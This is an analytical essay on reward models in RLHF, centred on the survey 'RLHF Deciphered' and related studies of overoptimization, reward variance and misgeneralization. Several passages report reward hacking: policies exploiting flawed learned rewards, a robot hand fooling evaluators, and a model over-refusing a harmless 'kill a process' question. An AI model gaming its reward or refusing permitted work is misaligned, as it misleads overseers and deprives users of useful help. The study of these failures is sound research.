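# "RLHF Deciphered": a critical analysis of reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback

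## The paper and the training method it examines

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine-learning system for a task that nobody can define with a formula. People judge samples of the system's behaviour, a separate neural network learns to predict those judgements, and a training algorithm then adjusts the system to raise the scores that this network gives it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues popularized the method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), which applied it to Atari games and simulated robots. Developers of large language models later adopted it to make chatbots follow instructions.

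Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) open *RLHF Deciphered* by asking why a method for mastering games should work on language models. Seven of the eight authors came from the University of Massachusetts Amherst, the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi, Princeton and Georgia Tech, and the eighth was an independent researcher. The paper appeared on the preprint server arXiv in April 2024 and, after peer review, in *ACM Computing Surveys* on 10 September 2025, as article 53 of volume 58, issue 2 (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025). The journal abstract is shorter than the 2024 one but lists the same limitations of the method.

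The paper begins with a formal analysis of the reward, the number the training algorithm uses to measure how good an output is, and follows it with a longer literature review. "RLHF Deciphered" argues that researchers had concentrated on improving parts of the original method, for example with a new training algorithm or a finer-grained reward, and had left its basic assumptions alone. Most of those assumptions concern the reward model, the network that stands in for human judges, so the analysis concentrates on it.

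### Objective mismatch

A language model starts out as a predictor of text. In pre-training, developers run it over an enormous corpus and adjust its parameters θ to minimize the average of

−log π_θ(next token | all tokens so far),

where a token is a word or a fragment of one and π_θ is the probability the model gives it. If the model gave the actual next token a probability of 0.5, the penalty is 0.69; at 0.01 it is 4.6. Nothing in this sum depends on whether the text is true or useful to anyone. A slip in an unimportant word can cost as much as a slip in the one word that matters, and a popular falsehood is, for this purpose, a good thing to predict.

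Developers train the model to capture the statistics of language, but people use it to get something done. Chaudhari and colleagues call the resulting problem "objective mismatch". Developers often can't fix it by training directly on the user's objective, because for many tasks nobody can write that objective down. Chaudhari and colleagues give the example of a request for something funny, where readers can tell whether a reply is funny but can't supply a formula for humour.

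"RLHF Deciphered" describes two ways to train a language model without first defining what makes an output good. The "behaviorist" approach is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect good answers written by people and train the model to imitate them. A model trained on good summaries, for example, learns to produce similar text without anyone having defined a good summary. In the "cognition-driven" approach, RLHF, developers try to infer the aim behind people's judgements and then optimize the model for it. Unlike imitation, RLHF requires assuming that this aim can be expressed as a function that assigns a number to each output, and that a neural network can approximate that function.

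RLHF's advantage over supervised fine-tuning comes from how it updates the model. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the demonstrated answers and gives no signal about bad ones. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and the algorithm weights each by its reward, so the model also learns from poor answers. Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that these updates are more informative and lead to better generalization. However, their comparison uses the true reward, which no developer has. The advantage therefore depends on the learned reward being accurate, as they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper.

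In practice, developers use both methods, starting with imitation. Reinforcement learning works poorly from a weak starting point, because a model that gives thousands of continuations similar probabilities will rarely sample a good one.

### From comparisons to a reward model

RLHF proper begins with data collection. Developers take a set of prompts, called contexts (c) in the paper, and have the model generate several outputs (o) for each. Human labellers then judge the outputs. The analysis assumes that a fixed function R*(c, o), the "oracular reward", underlies these judgements. Nobody can observe R* directly, but the labels provide evidence about it.

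Most developers ask labellers to compare outputs rather than rate each one. Chaudhari and colleagues explain that saying which of two answers is better takes less effort than giving each an exact score, and should produce fewer inconsistencies. Comparisons also yield more training examples, they note, since a ranking of N outputs contains N(N−1)/2 pairs. Ranking four outputs gives six pairs, while rating them gives four data points.

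Both reasons are weaker than they look. The six pairs overlap, since if A beats B and B beats C, comparing A with C adds nothing new, so the count overstates the information. On consistency, the review half of the same paper cites *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018), which found that annotators agreed with each other no better on comparisons than on ratings. "RLHF Deciphered" does not reconcile the two passages.

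The next step is to fit the reward model R_φ. Developers usually take a language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number. To train that number on comparisons they need a rule connecting rewards to choices, and the usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

Pr(o preferred to o′, given c) = 1 / (1 + exp(R_φ(c, o′) − R_φ(c, o))).

If the reward model gives one output a 2 and the other a 1, the difference is 1, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. The model predicts that labellers will choose the first output 73% of the time. Training adjusts φ to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. If a labeller picks the first output, the loss on that example is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the labeller picks the second, the loss is 1.31, and the update narrows the gap between the two rewards. Repeated updates of this kind eventually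 reverse their order.

If the rewards were 12 and 11, the difference would still be 1 and the prediction would still be 73%. Comparisons determine only the differences between rewards. Because labellers compare outputs to the same prompt, adding a different constant to the rewards for each prompt would not change any prediction. Multiplying the rewards by a constant would change the predictions. Rewards of 4 and 2, for example, give a prediction of 88%.

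The paper does not discuss the consequences of the missing constant. Its later analysis assumes that the encoding of feedback returns R*(c, o) exactly on every labelled pair, but under Bradley–Terry, even unlimited comparisons would determine R* only up to an unknown constant for each prompt. This does no harm in policy training, because the constant changes the expected reward of every possible policy by the same amount. However, a score of 5 on one prompt and 3 on another is no evidence that the first answer is better. A reward below zero also does not mean that an answer is bad, because feedback is "negative" only relative to the rewards of other answers to the same prompt.

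Chaudhari and colleagues describe reward modeling in Bayesian terms. The parameters φ are a hypothesis about what people want, the feedback is the evidence, and fitting the reward model means finding the most probable hypothesis given that evidence and some prior. This description doesn't change the procedure, but it shows that Bradley–Terry is one of several possible likelihoods. They urge readers to ask what happens under the others.

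### Training the policy

Once developers have a reward model, they can treat writing as a sequence of decisions and apply reinforcement learning to it. The standard framework is the Markov decision process, in which an agent observes a state, chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state that depends only on the current state and action. These terms apply to writing as follows, using the prompt "Name a primary colour" as an example.

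| Element | In text generation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state | The prompt | "Name a primary colour" |
| State | The prompt plus all tokens so far | "Name a primary colour" + "Red" |
| Action | The next token | A full stop |
| Policy | The language model's probabilities for the next token | 0.9 for a full stop, 0.1 for everything else |
| Transition | Append the chosen token | "Name a primary colour" + "Red." |
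| Reward | The reward model's score | One number for the finished answer |

The process has some unusual features. Its transitions are deterministic, since appending a given token to a text always gives the same result. The set of actions is very large, with 32,000 tokens available at each step in the LLaMA models that Chaudhari and colleagues use as their example. Any prompt can be a starting state. The people who judge the finished system may differ from those whose feedback trained the reward model.

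The paper's version of this table mistakenly defines the reward at step t as a function of the tokens before step t, which would leave the last token of every answer unscored. The running text correctly defines the reward as a function of both the state and the action. The difference rarely matters in practice, because most reward models score only complete outputs, so the sum over steps reduces to a single term.

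The usual training algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO). The language model writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and another network, the critic, estimates the expected reward at each point in an answer. PPO raises the probability of tokens that led to more reward than expected and lowers it for the rest. Subtracting the expected reward also keeps the arbitrary constant in the rewards from causing problems. PPO clips its objective so that a large change to a token's probability in a single update brings no extra gain.

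Left to itself, this process would drive the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highest, including nonsense that happens to score well. Developers therefore add a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The policy then maximizes the average of

R_φ(c, o) − β · log[π_θ(o | c) / π_start(o | c)],

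where π_start is the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. Say an answer has a reward of 2, the policy has made it ten times as likely as it was at the start, and β is 0.1. The penalty is 0.1 × log 10, or 0.23, and the answer counts for 1.77. A larger β keeps the policy closer to its origins, at the cost of learning less from the feedback.

Developers can repeat the whole cycle. As the policy improves, its answers start to differ from those the labellers saw, so developers collect labels on the new answers and use them to update the reward model. Chaudhari and colleagues consider this effective but slow and expensive.

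Recent recipes keep the last stage but do less work in the earlier ones. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model after pre-training, uses no new human labels in its RLHF stage. It takes its prompts from an existing preference dataset and its rewards from a ready-made open reward model, with a penalty on long answers. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), RLHF is the first of several reinforcement-learning stages, and the later ones, on mathematics and code, use rules or program execution to check answers. Its developers kept mathematical prompts out of the RLHF stage because the reward model was less reliable on them. When they included such prompts, the score on a set of competition problems fell by 2%. So since 2024, learned rewards have become somewhat less important for tasks where a computer can check the answer, though training for helpfulness and tone still depends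 on them.

### The review half and two neighbouring surveys

The second half of *RLHF Deciphered* returns to the same pipeline to survey the literature up to about the end of 2023. It is most useful on the kinds of feedback. Ratings are easy to collect, but annotators often disagree on them, and the order in which examples appear can bias the scores. Rankings help to separate outputs of similar quality but don't show why one is better, which a written comment can explain. Chaudhari and colleagues give the example of a model that has told a joke about some profession. If a labeller only calls it "inappropriate", that might mean that all jokes are wrong, or only this kind, and a one-sentence explanation would make clear which. They cite Scheurer and colleagues, who found in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) that such comments took labellers only about three times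 as long as comparisons. Few researchers had yet worked out how to use them in RLHF.

The review then covers the choice and screening of labellers, the size of the reward model, and the training algorithms, mainly PPO. On size, it cites *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which found that very large reward models could be unstable to train and that one about a thirtieth the size of the policy did well. *Nemotron-Cascade* has since found larger reward models more robust. The review finally covers alternatives: sampling many answers and keeping the one with the highest reward, having the model revise its own answers using written principles, and training directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model, as in direct preference optimization. Chaudhari and colleagues thought these methods were promising but had been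 tested only in narrow settings.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2025; first posted in 2023) is one of two related surveys. It covers the method across many fields, with the most detail on control and robotics, where many of the techniques began, and one section on language models. It is the better source on the origins of the ideas. *RLHF Deciphered* deals almost entirely with language models and covers in more detail what happens when the reward is wrong.

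*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) is closer to "RLHF Deciphered". Its 32 authors survey more than 250 papers and sort the flaws of RLHF by whether they arise in the human feedback, the reward model or the policy. They also separate problems that better practice could fix from "fundamental" ones, which developers could overcome only with a method that is no longer RLHF. They end by proposing rules for disclosure and auditing. Chaudhari and colleagues add a formal account of the reward model and of how its errors affect the policy, but they don't classify flaws in this way or address governance.

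Because of this narrower focus, the formal analysis leaves out errors in the feedback itself. It treats feedback as revealing R* accurately wherever people have given it, so errors arise only elsewhere. Casper and colleagues attribute much of the trouble with RLHF to the feedback. They cite Saunders and colleagues (2022), whose evaluators missed more than half of the critical errors in machine-written summaries despite having unlimited time. They also describe a robot hand that learned to move between the evaluators and an object, because on a flat image this looked the same as reaching for it. More labels of this kind would not have revealed what the evaluators wanted, and a reward model that fitted them perfectly would have been wrong even on its own training data.

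## The paper's case: limited feedback gives wrong rewards on new text

Chaudhari and colleagues argue that even with perfect labels, a reward model that reproduces every one of them will still give wrong scores to text unlike its training data, and that these errors will harm a language model trained on those scores.

### The argument from perfect feedback

The argument starts from the oracular reward R*, which Chaudhari and colleagues also use to define success. The performance of a policy π is its average true reward,

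J(π) = Σ_c d(c) Σ_o π(o | c) · R*(c, o),

where d(c) is the share of requests that consist of context c. RLHF has worked if J is higher afterwards than before. With R* hidden, developers can only compute the same average with the reward model R_φ in place of R*, but a rise in that figure may mean little if R_φ is wrong about the outputs in question.

Next comes Ω, the paper's symbol for whatever rule turns feedback into rewards. If labellers give ratings, Ω simply returns the rating. If they make comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model does the job. Because Chaudhari and colleagues leave Ω unspecified, their argument covers any kind of feedback, including judgements from another AI system. They assume that

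Ω(c, o, feedback) = R*(c, o) for every labelled pair.

Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so they can't provide quite this much information. But assuming they can makes the argument stronger, because rewards go wrong even then.

Developers now have a list of contexts, outputs and true rewards, and training the reward model becomes an ordinary regression problem. Chaudhari and colleagues assume a network flexible enough to fit the list exactly, but many different functions do so. For example, in a set of labelled answers to history questions, the more accurate answers might also be longer. Either a function that scores accuracy or one that scores length could then fit the labels. The two functions would give different scores to a long answer full of mistakes, and the labels don't determine which score is right. Chaudhari and colleagues argue that almost all the functions that fit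 the list fail to match R* outside it. They call the resulting errors misgeneralization and consider it one of the primary causes of reward hacking and of hallucination, the confident statement of falsehoods.

The argument applies even if the labellers are careful and the network is large. Its weak point is the step from claiming that almost all functions that fit the feedback are wrong to claiming that the function training finds is wrong. Training usually starts from a language model that already represents a good deal about the meaning of text, which makes it far more likely to find some of these functions than others. Chaudhari and colleagues say that the network's ability to generalize matters alongside the amount of data, but they offer no way to estimate that ability.

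Whether the problem is underdetermined depends on how much of the network developers train. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a simple reward model that computes a weighted sum of the features a language model extracts from a text. LLaMA 7B, a fairly small model, has 4,096 such features. If developers froze the features and fitted only the weights, 100,000 varied comparisons would be more than enough to determine them, and a more likely problem would be that no set of weights fits all the labels. In practice, developers usually train the whole network, which has billions of parameters, so the paper's description applies.

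### An objection to the oracular reward

Chaudhari and colleagues base their claim that R* exists on the "reward hypothesis", the view that any goal amounts to maximizing the total of some numerical reward. They add that the hypothesis "may be challenged" and cite one paper, without describing its argument.

That paper is by Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. Most work on RLHF assumes that people compare two stretches of behaviour by adding up the reward in each. Knox and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a brick wall at high speed and another that escapes a crash with a scrape. The car about to crash has lost nothing yet, so it has the higher total, but most people would prefer the driving of the one that got away. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by regret, meaning how far behaviour falls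 short of the best available. When actions have predictable results,

regret = V*(start) − [sum of rewards + V*(end)],

where V*(s) is the most reward anyone could still collect from situation s. They collected human judgements of routes in a simple delivery game and found that regret predicted them better than summed reward did. It also led to learned rewards that produced better behaviour.

Knox and colleagues also assume a hidden true reward, so none of this counts against R*. They dispute how people's choices follow from that reward, which is an objection to a particular Ω. The objection has no effect in the case that Chaudhari and colleagues analyse, a single prompt and a complete answer. Two answers to the same prompt have the same V*(start), and since both are finished, V*(end) is zero. The difference in regret is then just the difference in reward, as Knox and colleagues point out.

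The objection has more force in a conversation, where a reply isn't the end of the task. A clarifying question gives the user nothing immediately but may be the best reply. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when people judge by regret but developers assume they judge by summed reward. The network then learns the "optimal advantage", the amount by which an action lowers the best achievable total. Chatbot training often optimizes each reply as if nothing came after it. This would be short-sighted with an ordinary reward, but it is correct with an advantage, which already accounts for later consequences. Knox and colleagues conclude that the mistake does little harm if the highest learned value in every situation is zero. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025)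 also reports that the standard method for language models follows from either assumption.

The case for misgeneralization therefore holds despite the objection, because the network has to extend what it learned to text that nobody labelled, whether it is learning a reward or an advantage. Disagreement among people is a harder problem for a single R*, which has to average their views.

### How much text the labels cover

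Chaudhari and colleagues measure the shortage of feedback with two ratios. Context coverage, κ, is the number of contexts with feedback divided by the number of possible contexts. Output coverage, ρ, is the number of outputs with feedback divided by the number of possible outputs for those contexts.

Both are tiny. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁵, possible outputs of ten tokens, roughly the length of a short sentence. A million labelled outputs of that length would give a ρ of about 10⁻³⁹, and a thousand times as many would raise it only to 10⁻³⁶. Real answers often run to hundreds of tokens, which would make ρ far smaller.

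However, nearly every problem that neural networks solve looks hopeless by this measure. There are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades per pixel. Networks trained on 60,000 handwritten digits in this format misclassify fewer than one in a hundred new ones. This works because the test images come from the same tiny subset of possible images as the training images.

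Most of the 10⁴⁵ outputs are likewise gibberish that no reasonable policy would write, and a reward model can be wrong about nearly all of them without consequence. Weighting each output by the probability that the policy produces it would be more informative. By that standard, the usual data are much better than ρ suggests. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard recipe, in which labellers compare answers sampled from the same model that reinforcement learning starts from. The labels are therefore concentrated on the kind of text the policy produces at the start of training. Rafailov and colleagues add that the KL penalty keeps the policy near the text on which the reward model is accurate.

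The worry remains because long answers seldom repeat word for word. Almost everything the policy writes is therefore new to the reward model, even under the better measure, and accuracy depends on how closely the new answers resemble the labelled ones. The comparison with digits also fails because handwriting doesn't change to exploit a network's mistakes, whereas reinforcement learning moves the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including outputs that it overrates. The labels therefore become less representative as training goes on. This shift is a better reason to expect wrong rewards than the size of κ or ρ, and it would occur even with a much larger dataset.

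The definitions behind the ratios also contain an error. The paper treats labelled contexts and labelled outputs as separate sets and assumes correct rewards for every combination of the two. With four distinct answers to each of 100,000 prompts, there are 40 billion combinations. Labellers would have judged only 400,000 of them, and most of the rest pair a prompt with an answer to some other question.

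### From wrong scores to a worse policy

Wrong scores matter only if they change what the language model writes. To show how they do, Chaudhari and colleagues use a known formula for the policy that best balances reward against the KL penalty. Suppose training has reached that optimum. Moving a sliver of probability from one answer to another can't improve matters, so the quantity

R_φ(c, o) − β · log[π_rlhf(o | c) / π_pre(o | c)]

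must be the same for every answer to a given prompt. Here π_pre is the paper's symbol for the starting model, and π_rlhf is the trained policy. Rearranging gives

π_rlhf(o | c) = π_pre(o | c) · exp(R_φ(c, o)/β) / Z(c).

Z(c) is the sum of π_pre(o | c) · exp(R_φ(c, o)/β) over all possible outputs, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Chaudhari and colleagues leave it out and write "proportional to", while Rafailov and colleagues give the full formula. Training with PPO only approximates this optimal policy.

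When one answer scores β points higher than another, the formula multiplies its relative odds by e, or about 2.7. A small β therefore makes the policy very sensitive to the scores, whether or not they are correct.

For example, developers might train the policy on a prompt that no labeller saw. The prompt has two possible answers, which are equally likely before training. Their true rewards are 1 and 0, but the reward model swaps them. After training with β = 1, the policy gives the good answer with probability 1/(1 + e), or about 0.27. Its average true reward is also 0.27, because the other answer earns 0. With a correct reward model, the average would be 0.73.

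| β | True reward with correct scores | True reward with reversed scores | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.525 | 0.475 | 0.05 |

Without reinforcement learning, the average is 0.5. A strong penalty limits the damage from the reversed scores, but it also removes nearly all the benefit of correct ones.

Chaudhari and colleagues generalize this into an expression for the performance gap ΔJ, the difference in J between a policy trained on R* and one trained on R_φ. They split the contexts used for evaluation into those with feedback and a set C′ of those without. They then write each policy as the starting model multiplied by the exponential of its reward. On contexts with feedback they set R_φ equal to R*, so those terms cancel when they subtract one policy's performance from the other's. What remains is

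ΔJ ∝ Σ_{c in C′} Σ_o d(c) · π_pre(o | c) · |exp(R*(c, o)/β) − exp(R_φ(c, o)/β)| · R*(c, o).

"RLHF Deciphered" concludes from this that the gap grows with the reward model's error on new contexts, and that each error has a larger effect when the output is likely and its true reward is high. It also infers that a heavier KL penalty reduces the misalignment, because β divides the rewards inside the exponentials. The heavier penalty also keeps both policies closer to the starting model, which lowers the performance of even the policy trained on R*.

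### Errors in the derivation

None of the works cited here makes the criticisms that follow, which come from checking the algebra.

The most serious mistake is dropping Z(c). It depends on the prompt and the reward function, so it differs between the two policies and can't be treated as a constant of proportionality. If the reward model scores the earlier two answers, worth 1 and 0, as 2 and 1, it has added 1 to both scores. This leaves the policy unchanged, so the true gap is zero. At β = 1, though, the paper's expression gives ½ × |e − e²| × 1, or about 2.3, which no constant of proportionality can turn into zero. Rewards learned from comparisons always contain an arbitrary constant of this kind, so the expression would give a large gap even for a reward model with nothing wrong with it.

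The expression can also miss a severe failure in which the reward model overrates a bad answer, as happens in reward hacking. If the reward model correctly gives the good answer a 1 but gives the worthless one a 5, then at β = 1 the policy writes the good answer only 1.8% of the time, and its true reward is 0.71 lower than it would be with correct scores. The paper's expression still gives zero, because the good answer's score has no error and the bad answer's error is multiplied by its true reward of 0.

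Another problem is that the derivation assumes R_φ equals R* for every output to a labelled context, even though labellers saw only a few outputs to each prompt, as ρ was meant to show. A policy that learns to give an unlabelled, overrated answer to a familiar prompt loses true reward just as it would on a new prompt, but this assumption removes those losses from the paper's ΔJ.

Finally, the set C′ combines unlabelled prompts used in policy training with prompts that appear only after deployment. Developers can train on unlabelled prompts because the reward model can score any text, and the formula for the trained policy applies to those prompts. The reward model never scored answers to the deployment prompts during training, so the policy's behavior on them depends on how the language model itself generalizes, which the formula doesn't determine.

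The definition of J, with both policies properly normalized, still gives a usable result for prompts in policy training. When β is large compared with the differences in reward, the gap on a given prompt is approximately

(1/β) · [variance of R* − covariance of R_φ and R*],

with both quantities taken over the starting model's answers. In the reversed example the variance is 0.25 and the covariance −0.25, so at β = 10 the formula gives 0.05, as in the table. Adding a constant to the scores changes neither quantity. What matters under a strong penalty is whether the scores rise and fall with true quality among the answers the model already tends to write.

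The paper's qualitative account mostly holds. The policy favours high-scoring outputs whether or not the scores are correct, and a very large β shrinks both the harm and the benefit. But the claim that a heavier penalty reduces the gap is not always true. Suppose the reward model ranks the two answers correctly but scores them 0.5 and 0 instead of 1 and 0. The gap is 0.007 at β = 0.1, 0.11 at β = 1 and 0.01 at β = 10. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 widens the gap because a light penalty lets even a score of 0.5 push the policy to the right answer.

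The trade-off in β is easier to see when the reward model is mostly right. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans describes a model with three possible answers. Two have a probability of 49% each and true qualities of 0.9 and 0.6, and the reward model ranks them correctly. The third has a probability of 2% and a quality of 0.4, but it receives the highest score. Gans shows that average quality starts at 0.743 and falls towards 0.4 as β approaches zero and the third answer becomes nearly certain.

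By the formula, lowering β first improves quality, to 0.82 at β = 0.1 and about 0.86 at β = 0.03, as the policy shifts from the mediocre common answer to the good one. Quality then drops to 0.78 at β = 0.01 and 0.55 at β = 0.005. The best penalty in this example depends on how rare the overrated answer is and how far its score exceeds the good one's, and neither κ nor ρ measures either.

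## Does a more accurate reward model give a better language model?

Chaudhari and colleagues write that a policy "can only be as good (or bad) as the reward signal" that trains it, and they want a large share of future research to go into improving reward models. Experiments confirm that a flawed reward can ruin a policy, but they don't show that the reward model with the most accurate rankings trains the best policy.

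### Overoptimization

Researchers need a measure of true quality to detect when a policy gets worse while its score rises, but human labels are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers and treated its scores as the true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, and optimized policies against the smaller models.

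The small models' scores kept rising, while the "gold" score from the large model rose, peaked and then fell. Gao and colleagues plotted it against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and the starting model. With best-of-n sampling, where the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − bd),

where α and b are fitted constants. The score peaks at d = α/2b and is back where it started at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues fitted this curve to results for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, log d replaces the d inside the brackets.

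Larger reward models and more data gave higher gold scores, which supports Chaudhari and colleagues. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier and didn't raise the peak gold score, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, estimate how much the data matters. In their experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 comparisons, and the best achievable improvement grew roughly as

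√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence that developers allow. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, so it raises the ceiling by only about 41%. Collecting more labels of the same kind is therefore a slow way to a better policy.

A low average error also gives less protection against a bad policy than it seems to. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, proved that a sufficiently low test error guarantees a nearly optimal policy. But for any fixed error above zero, there are realistic data distributions on which a reward model can have that error and still produce a bad policy. Regularization methods such as those in RLHF don't remove the problem.

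A small example shows both results. Suppose every answer to a prompt deserves a reward of 5, except for one bad kind that deserves 0. The reward model scores every answer correctly except the bad kind, which it gives 10. If one in 10,000 answers is bad before training, the reward model's average error is only 0.001. With a penalty weight of β = 0.5, the odds of a bad answer are e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times higher under the optimal policy. That policy gives bad answers 69% of the time, and its true reward drops from almost 5 to about 1.6. If only one in a billion answers had been bad before training, fewer than one in 40,000 would be bad afterward.

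Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked in *Catastrophic Goodhart* when a KL penalty can contain such errors. They write the learned reward as true quality plus an error, and the answer depends on how often extreme errors occur. If the errors are "heavy-tailed", meaning that very large ones are rare but not exponentially rare, a policy can get an enormous reward while staying very close to the starting model. Suppose an answer with a probability of one in a billion has a reward of a million. Raising its probability to one in 100,000 adds 10 to the average reward but less than 0.0001 to the KL divergence. The other 99,999 in every 100,000 answers are no better than before.

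Kwa and colleagues prove that if a reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty eventually makes true quality arbitrarily high. They tested two open reward models and found scores that looked light-tailed. An automated search for high-scoring text found nothing worth exploiting, since using the best result in 1% of answers would have raised the average score by about 0.02 while adding 13 units of KL divergence.

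Gao and colleagues still saw true scores fall. They note that independent, normally distributed errors would slow the rise in true quality but not reverse it. If their reward models were also light-tailed, the fall probably came from errors that were not independent and that grew in the direction training pushed the policy. Kwa and colleagues also doubt that real errors are independent.

The same rise and fall appears when an AI judge scores answers against a written list of criteria, or rubric. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions using a weaker judge's scores. Both that judge and a stronger one periodically graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. The weaker judge's score climbed to 72%, but the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and was lower after another 360 steps of training.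 On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak.

The stronger judge is also an AI model, so the size of the gap between the scores proves little. A constant bias couldn't make one curve fall while the other rises, but a bias that changes with the policy's style could. Yang and colleagues reduced the decline by leaving out a random 30–50% of the criteria at each step, so the policy could rely less on any one shortcut. Leaving out half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4% on science and by 2 points on medicine. Peak scores changed much less, so stopping training at the right moment would have given most of the same benefit.

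### When the habit spreads beyond the reward

A policy can also behave badly on prompts where no reward model scored it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company traced many of them to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, one of the rewards used to train this personality scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem.

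That is an error in the reward, which was meant to encourage playfulness but in practice favored a particular word. OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without them. The company concludes that the habit transferred to those samples. It also found many such words in the example answers used for later supervised fine-tuning, so successive models could learn the habit by imitation. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality but still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4.

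Even if users of the Nerdy setting had loved goblins, and the reward had correctly favoured mentioning them, the model could still have started mentioning goblins to everyone else. A more accurate reward for the Nerdy setting would not have prevented that. Developers would have needed to penalize goblins in ordinary conversations or keep the affected answers out of later training data.

Chaudhari and colleagues don't distinguish these two kinds of failure in their own example. An early Llama 2 chat model, asked "How to kill a process?", refused on ethical grounds, although the question was about stopping a computer program. They suggest that the model had generalized from training examples in which it refused violent requests, and they present this as a case of imperfect rewards. But they don't report how the reward model would have scored a refusal and a helpful reply. The reward was wrong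 if the refusal scored higher, but if the helpful reply did, the policy had overgeneralized from correct refusals, and the remedy is to include such prompts in policy training.

A policy can also do better by generalizing. Chaudhari and colleagues mention models that were fine-tuned only in English but followed instructions in several languages. A policy can therefore be better or worse than we would expect from its reward signal.

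### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) present the strongest challenge to the focus on accuracy in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*. Accuracy is the share of answer pairs that a reward model puts in the right order. It ignores how far apart the scores are, which training depends on. If all the answers the policy tends to write score about the same, none beats the average by much, and the algorithm has almost no signal to learn from.

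Razin and colleagues measure this with the reward variance, the variance of the scores over the policy's own answers. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to

(reward variance)^(−1/3).

If two equally likely answers have true rewards of 1 and 0, a reward model that scores them 0.51 and 0.50 has perfect accuracy, but the variance of its scores is 10,000 times smaller than that of the true rewards, and the lower bound on training time is about 22 times higher. Multiplying all the scores by 100 would fix this example. Multiplying wouldn't help if the reward model also gave far higher or lower scores to answers that the policy almost never writes, because those scores would grow too.

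They also prove, for a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every answer, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. This can happen if the inaccurate model scores a single good answer far above all the others. Because reward variance depends on the policy's answers, the best reward model for one policy may be a poor one for another.

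To test this, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with several rewards. A separate reward model again served as the true reward. Five of the rewards came from models trained on different mixtures of Pythia's own answers and answers from an existing dataset. Another was the true reward with its scores moved closer together but kept in the same order.

| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's answers | Accuracy on dataset answers |
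|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from Pythia's answers only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned from an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Learned from dataset answers only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass through the training prompts, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with true improvement, while accuracy on Pythia's answers had a correlation of −0.28. The squeezed reward did much worse than less accurate rewards. For the first couple of passes, one of the learned rewards worked better than the true reward.

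The negative correlation comes from a handful of rewards, one of them deliberately squeezed, and Razin and colleagues say that other selections can give a different relationship, so it doesn't mean that accuracy hurts. Among the five learned rewards, accuracy on Pythia's answers and variance rise together, so that part of the experiment can't separate their effects. The best predictor was an average of variance and accuracy, with a correlation of 0.94.

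A result from the previous section helps explain why the combination works. Under a strong KL penalty, the true improvement on a prompt is approximately the covariance of R_φ and R*, divided by β. For a given prompt and starting model, this is proportional to the correlation between the two rewards times the standard deviation of R_φ, so a reward model will produce little improvement if either is very low.

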